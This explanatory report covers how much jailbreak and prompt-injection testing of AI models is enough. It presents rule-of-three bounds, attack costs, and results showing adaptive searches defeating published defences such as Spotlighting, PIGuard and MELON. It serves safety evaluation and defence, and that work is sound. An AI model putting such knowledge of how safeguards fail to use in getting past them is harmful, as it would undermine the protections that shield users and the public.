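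American policy has so far been stricter with hosted models than with open ones, as the June order against two Claude models shows. Washington debated a ban on open weights over the summer but, according to Mozilla, declined to adopt one. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they are applied at the right points, because developers lose control once they publish the weights.

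## Attack costs and the size of evaluation budgets

Developers and governments that test a model before release have to decide how much testing is enough. If testers find no jailbreak, the model may be hard to break, or they may have stopped too soon. To tell which, we need to know how many attacks they tried, what kinds, and how their spending compares with what an attacker might spend.

### What an empty search can rule out

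Suppose a tester draws attacks at random, and each has the same independent chance, *p*, of working. The chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To get a 95% upper limit on *p*, the tester finds the value at which an empty search would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

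*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations from a space of more than 100 million, and none was a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By the statistical rule of three, this implies with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of the combinations work, so the space could still contain about 300,000 universal jailbreaks.

Random testing can't realistically bring that number down to zero. If exactly one combination worked, a tester would have to try 95 million to have a 95% chance of finding it. FAR.AI's random search of Grok 4.5 cost $3.65 per combination, and at that rate 95 million tries would cost about $350 million.

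An attacker cares less about how many jailbreaks exist than about how long it takes to find one. If a tester spends *S* and finds nothing, then with 95% confidence, an attacker who searches the same way with a budget of *B* has at most a 1 − e^(−3*B*/*S*) chance of success.

| Tester's spending compared with the attacker's | Highest chance of success the attacker could still have |
|---|---|
| The same | 95% |
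| 3 times as much | 63% |
| 10 times as much | 26% |
| 30 times as much | 10% |
| 60 times as much | 5% |
| 300 times as much | 1% |

An evaluator therefore has to spend many times more than the attacker before failing to find an attack is good evidence that the attacker would fail too. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* considers a novice with less than $30,000. To conclude that the novice's chance of success is at most 5%, an evaluator would need to spend about $1.8 million without finding a successful attack.

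Missed successes weaken the result further. If one reply decides each trial and the judge misses 23.6% of real successes, as FAR.AI's did, 1,000 trials provide only as much evidence as 764 trials with no misses. The upper limit then rises from 0.3% to about 0.39%.

### Attacks that the sample leaves out

The rule of three applies only to attacks sampled the same way as those in the test, and real attackers don't choose at random. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the combinations that FAR.AI's expert chose were universal jailbreaks more than 25 times as often as the random ones, so testing only random combinations would have badly underestimated what a skilled person could do.

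Software testers have worked on a similar problem for years. In fuzzing, a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to another program to make it fail. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) asked when it is safe to stop a fuzzer that has found no bugs and called for a way to weigh the costs and benefits of continuing.

*STADS* (2018) treats testing like a biologist's search for new species. The tester counts every new kind of behaviour, including harmless ones, and estimates the chance that the next input will reveal another. A new vulnerability would also be a new kind of behaviour, so the next input is at most this likely to reveal one.

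The usual estimate of the chance that the next attempt will produce a new kind of partial failure, known as Good-Turing, is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of attempts. For example, if 10,000 attempts on an AI model produce 40 kinds of partial failure, 12 of which appear only once (invented figures), the chance is about 0.12%. If new kinds are still turning up often, the testers have stopped too early, even if they haven't found a jailbreak.

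A tester who repeatedly checks such an estimate and stops as soon as it looks good will sometimes stop after a run of lucky results. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops a limit that stays valid no matter when the tester stops, which suits a developer deciding from day to day whether to release.

These methods still assume that the trials are independent draws from one source. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that fuzzing provides little or no evidence about what remains undiscovered. Biologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching two samples and counting how many fish appear in both. With software, it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw, and two samples of flaws aren't independent. Jailbreaks have both problems,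 especially when an attacker model learns from each reply.

### Defences that passed fixed tests

The clearest evidence that fixed tests can mislead comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), which tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. Earlier tests of such defences had typically used fixed lists of known attacks or generic search tools with small budgets. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each defence, and these succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

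Attackers had a reported success rate of 2% against Meta-SecAlign, the hardened model that *Claudini* later attacked. The adaptive search raised that rate to 96%. It also succeeded on every HarmBench request against Circuit Breakers, a defense that trains a model to resist known jailbreaks.

The table shows some of the prompt-injection results. In each scenario, an AI agent with office tools reads material containing the attacker's text. The fixed attack uses one standard wording, while the adaptive search revises its text for up to 800 queries.

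| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (marks off parts of the prompt) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Model Armor (Google's commercial filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard (a classifier) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (runs the agent twice and compares its actions) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

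The fixed attack failed in all 80 scenarios on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence. The rule of three would put the upper limit on its success rate at just under 4%. That limit may well be right for the fixed attack, but it doesn't apply to the adaptive search, which succeeded in 75% of the scenarios.

Adapting the attack took few queries. The median for successful searches ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence, and most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200. The team didn't try to find the fewest queries needed to break each defence, so these numbers could probably be lower.

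Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario and the search had only one run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

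Most of the 12 defences were research designs, and the team generally tested them one at a time, so commercial safeguards with several layers may resist attacks better. Even so, GPT-5.6 Sol showed a similar gap. It resisted FAR.AI's ready-made attacks but not those of the UK AI Security Institute's experts, who could adapt their attacks.

### Naming the attacker that a safety claim covers

A claim that a model is safe from jailbreaks should specify the attacker's budget, skills and access. For example, a developer might claim that a novice with $30,000 and no inside knowledge has at most a 5% chance of finding a universal jailbreak for biology.

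*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* counts a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it, and uses a curve to relate time spent to the chance of success. As an invented example, suppose 80 of 100 novices give up while their chance of success is still 1%, and the other 20 persist until it reaches 10%. The expected number of successes is 2.8, and the 20 who persist account for 2 of them. A short test would mostly measure the danger from the 80 who give up.

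OpenAI describes the kinds of attacker it worries about, including moderately skilled people with few resources who attack poorly protected targets, but doesn't give their budgets. The adaptive jailbreak test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, covers a range of attacker budgets, but only for the model without its classifiers. OpenAI treats the results as a rough guide and expects them to vary more at high budgets, where both the model and the automated grader have to withstand every attack.

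Results at several budgets are more useful than a single score, because readers can find the result for the kind of attacker they are worried about. But to compare those budgets with a limit such as $30,000, readers also need to know what each unit of budget costs.

Researchers disagree about which unit to use for attack budgets. He et al. count calls to the target model, since every black-box attack makes them and anyone can count them. Each call also exposes the attacker to rate limits and bans. Other researchers add up all the computing used by the attacker, target and judge models. This total includes work that the call count leaves out, but outsiders can't measure how much computing a closed model uses.

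The number of calls is probably the better measure of attack effort for hosted models, and the amount of computing for open-weight models, where nobody can ban the attacker. *Claudini* accordingly gives every white-box attack the same computing budget. Neither measure includes skilled labour, so a safety claim should also state the expert hours.

### Dividing a testing budget

Testing finds weaknesses that a developer can repair and provides some assurance about the version it releases. Each repair changes the system, so only tests of the final version directly support that assurance. A developer that spends its whole testing budget before the last repair will release a version it hasn't tested.

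Repeated rounds also make it more likely that a model passes by luck. Suppose a developer keeps repairing a model until a search finds no successful attack. A version whose weakness is exactly at the 95% limit has a 5% chance of passing. Over ten such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The developer can reduce this risk by requiring, after each failure, that the next search run longer without finding an attack.

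A developer looking for weaknesses should spend its next dollar on whichever method finds new ones most cheaply. Suppose an automated search costs $200,000 and finds eight distinct jailbreaks, while experts costing $50,000 find five, including three the search missed. The search cost $25,000 per jailbreak, and the experts cost about $17,000 per additional one. The developer should spend more on experts until each new jailbreak they find costs more than one found by the search.

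Starting new automated searches may work better than extending old ones, since Nasr and colleagues saw large differences between runs and little improvement late in each one. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (2026) likewise predicts diminishing returns as a defender's budget grows. It recommends concentrating on high-risk groups of attacks, and on defences that work against many of them, rather than covering everything evenly. The paper's conclusions come from a mathematical model, so a developer should still check where its own returns are falling.

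Checking apparent successes can cost as much as finding them. FAR.AI's judge has a 2.3% false-alarm rate, so it would wrongly flag about 920 of the 40,000 replies from the first stage of a random search if nearly all the attacks failed. Paying a person $100 an hour to check them, at three minutes each, would cost $4,600, more than the whole random search of Grok 4.5. FAR.AI's staged screening avoids most of this work.

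Human reviewers also make mistakes. FAR.AI's reviewers first labelled five of 100 replies from GPT-5.5 as jailbroken, but reclassified all five when they checked again without seeing the earlier verdicts. When a model rarely fails, careful checking can make the difference between a result of several jailbreaks and a result of none.

Nobody has measured the best division of a testing budget, but a developer with $1 million might start with something like this:

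| Use | First allocation | Reason to spend more |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search | $300,000 | It still finds new kinds of jailbreak cheaply |
| Human experts | $200,000 | They keep finding jailbreaks that the search misses |
| Checking successes and a sample of failures | $100,000 | Judges and people often disagree |
| Retesting repairs and the final version | $400,000 | Repairs fail, or the final version changes |

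Even if evaluators spent the whole $400,000 searching the final version and found no successful attack, they could put an attacker's chance of success at 10% or less only if the attacker had no more than about $13,000 and searched in the same way.

### Whether cheaper attacks help testers first

When attacks become cheaper to generate, developers may benefit before attackers do. A developer can run new tools on a model before anyone else has access to it and fix the weaknesses it finds. *Claudini* argues that automated research into attacks should become the minimum standard for testing a defence. If developers did this, attackers using the same tools after release would find fewer easy weaknesses.

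But attackers can wait for a better method or a careless update, while the developer has to protect the model the whole time. Attackers can also share their results, so a jailbreak published by one is available to all. If 2,000 people each spend $500 on different attacks, their combined budget is $1 million. By the rule of three, that group could have up to a 95% chance of breaking a model that survived a $1 million search. If they all try the same public tricks, their combined search covers much less.

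If lower prices let both the tester and the attacker afford twice as many attempts, the attacker's highest possible chance of success stays the same, because the limits in the first table depend on the ratio of the tester's spending to the attacker's. Lower prices help the developer if it has better tools than attackers or uses the extra attempts to find and repair more weaknesses.

The developer of a hosted model can keep that advantage by continuing to test the model after release. OpenAI says it will run automated red teaming of GPT-5.6 continuously and that it has a rapid-response team for reported jailbreaks. For an open-weight model, the advantage mostly ends when people download the weights.

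### The resources of outside evaluators

Outside evaluators usually have far less computing power than developers, but some get information that ordinary attackers lack. The table compares tests from 2025 and 2026.

| Testers | Published resources | Access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated search of GPT-5.6 | More than 700,000 A100-equivalent hours, or roughly $1 million | The developer's own systems |
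| Four private organisations testing GPT-5.6 | More than a month, starting on 3 June 2026 | A special connection that mirrored the product, the monitor's reasoning, and live classifier results |
| UK AI Security Institute testing GPT-5.6 | Several rounds, with jailbreaks often found within hours | The monitor's reasoning, live classifier results, and the exact wording of policies |
| FAR.AI's random searches | About $3,650 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro | The providers' ordinary programming interfaces |
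| Contest run by Nasr and colleagues | More than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes | The agent's reasoning and actions, but no notice of which defences were running |
| Anthropic's public demo in February 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours and $55,000 in prizes | A public demo with an automated grader |

OpenAI's search cost about 200 times as much as FAR.AI's search of Gemini, yet the Institute found jailbreaks that OpenAI's search had missed. Skill and access can make up for a smaller budget. In one of Nasr and colleagues' tests, the search beat the MELON defence 76% of the time with no information about how the defence worked, and 95% of the time with a full description.

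Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends giving red teams extra advantages to make up for the much greater effort a real attacker might put in. But nobody has established how many hours of work a description of the safeguards saves. A jailbreak that takes six hours with that description might take an outsider 12 hours or several weeks without it.

The same document recommends separating the red team from the people who build the safeguards, so that the two groups don't share blind spots. OpenAI says its private testers have worked with it over many launches, which saves time because they already know its systems. But long relationships may lead testers to look in familiar places, so a developer should probably spend part of its budget on newcomers.

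Outside evaluators also work to the developer's schedule. The four private organisations had a little over a month to test GPT-5.6 before release, while OpenAI was still changing the safeguards. Attackers can study the released model for as long as it is available. An outside evaluator can't match that effort, but it can check whether the developer's claims hold against the attacker the developer specifies, provided it can test the final version.

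### When to stop testing

Gordon and Loeb's rule for security spending also works for testing: a developer should stop when the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected harm. In other words, it should continue while:

chance that the next dollar finds a new weakness × harm prevented by repairing it > $1

The harm prevented is the chance that attackers would otherwise find and use the weakness, times the harm they would do, times the share of that harm a repair would stop. It includes harm to people other than the developer. The developer should subtract the cost of the repair and the harm from any extra refusals to honest users.

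Suppose attackers have a 10% chance of finding and using a weakness, that using it would cause $2 million of harm, and that a repair would prevent 80% of that harm at negligible cost. Finding the weakness is then worth $160,000. The developer should keep testing as long as finding another weakness like it costs less than that.

If the search finds nothing, the developer doesn't know what the next weakness would cost to find. The rule of three gives a cautious estimate. After the developer spends *S* without success, the chance of a find per dollar is at most about 3/*S*. Testing stops being worthwhile once *S* exceeds three times the value of a find, which in this example is $480,000.

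Once testing has found some weaknesses, the developer can track how quickly new ones appear. Talokar and colleagues use survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, to estimate the chance that the next attack plan will succeed after all the earlier ones have failed. If that chance is falling, more testing of the same kind is less useful. A different kind of test may still be worthwhile, because adaptive attacks can succeed long after fixed ones stop working.

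For catastrophic harms, the rule depends on probabilities that nobody knows. Suppose a biological attack would do $100 billion of harm and repairing a weakness in the model would prevent 80% of it. If attackers have a one-in-10,000 chance of using the weakness successfully, finding it is worth $8 million, and the developer should stop searching only after spending $24 million without finding anything. If the chance is one in a million, the developer can stop after spending $240,000. OpenAI's search for GPT-5.6 jailbreaks cost roughly $1 million, which is between these two search budgets.

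*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but that researchers still need to work out how that difficulty relates to overall risk. It is also unclear how many attackers a repair would stop, how many would switch to another model, and how often a repair also blocks attacks related to the one testers reported.

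Reaching the stopping point means only that more testing of that kind is no longer worth its cost, not that the model is safe to release. If experts keep finding universal jailbreaks for about $600 each after every round of repairs, more testing is still worth its cost under the rule, but the developer would probably do better to redesign the safeguards or delay the release.
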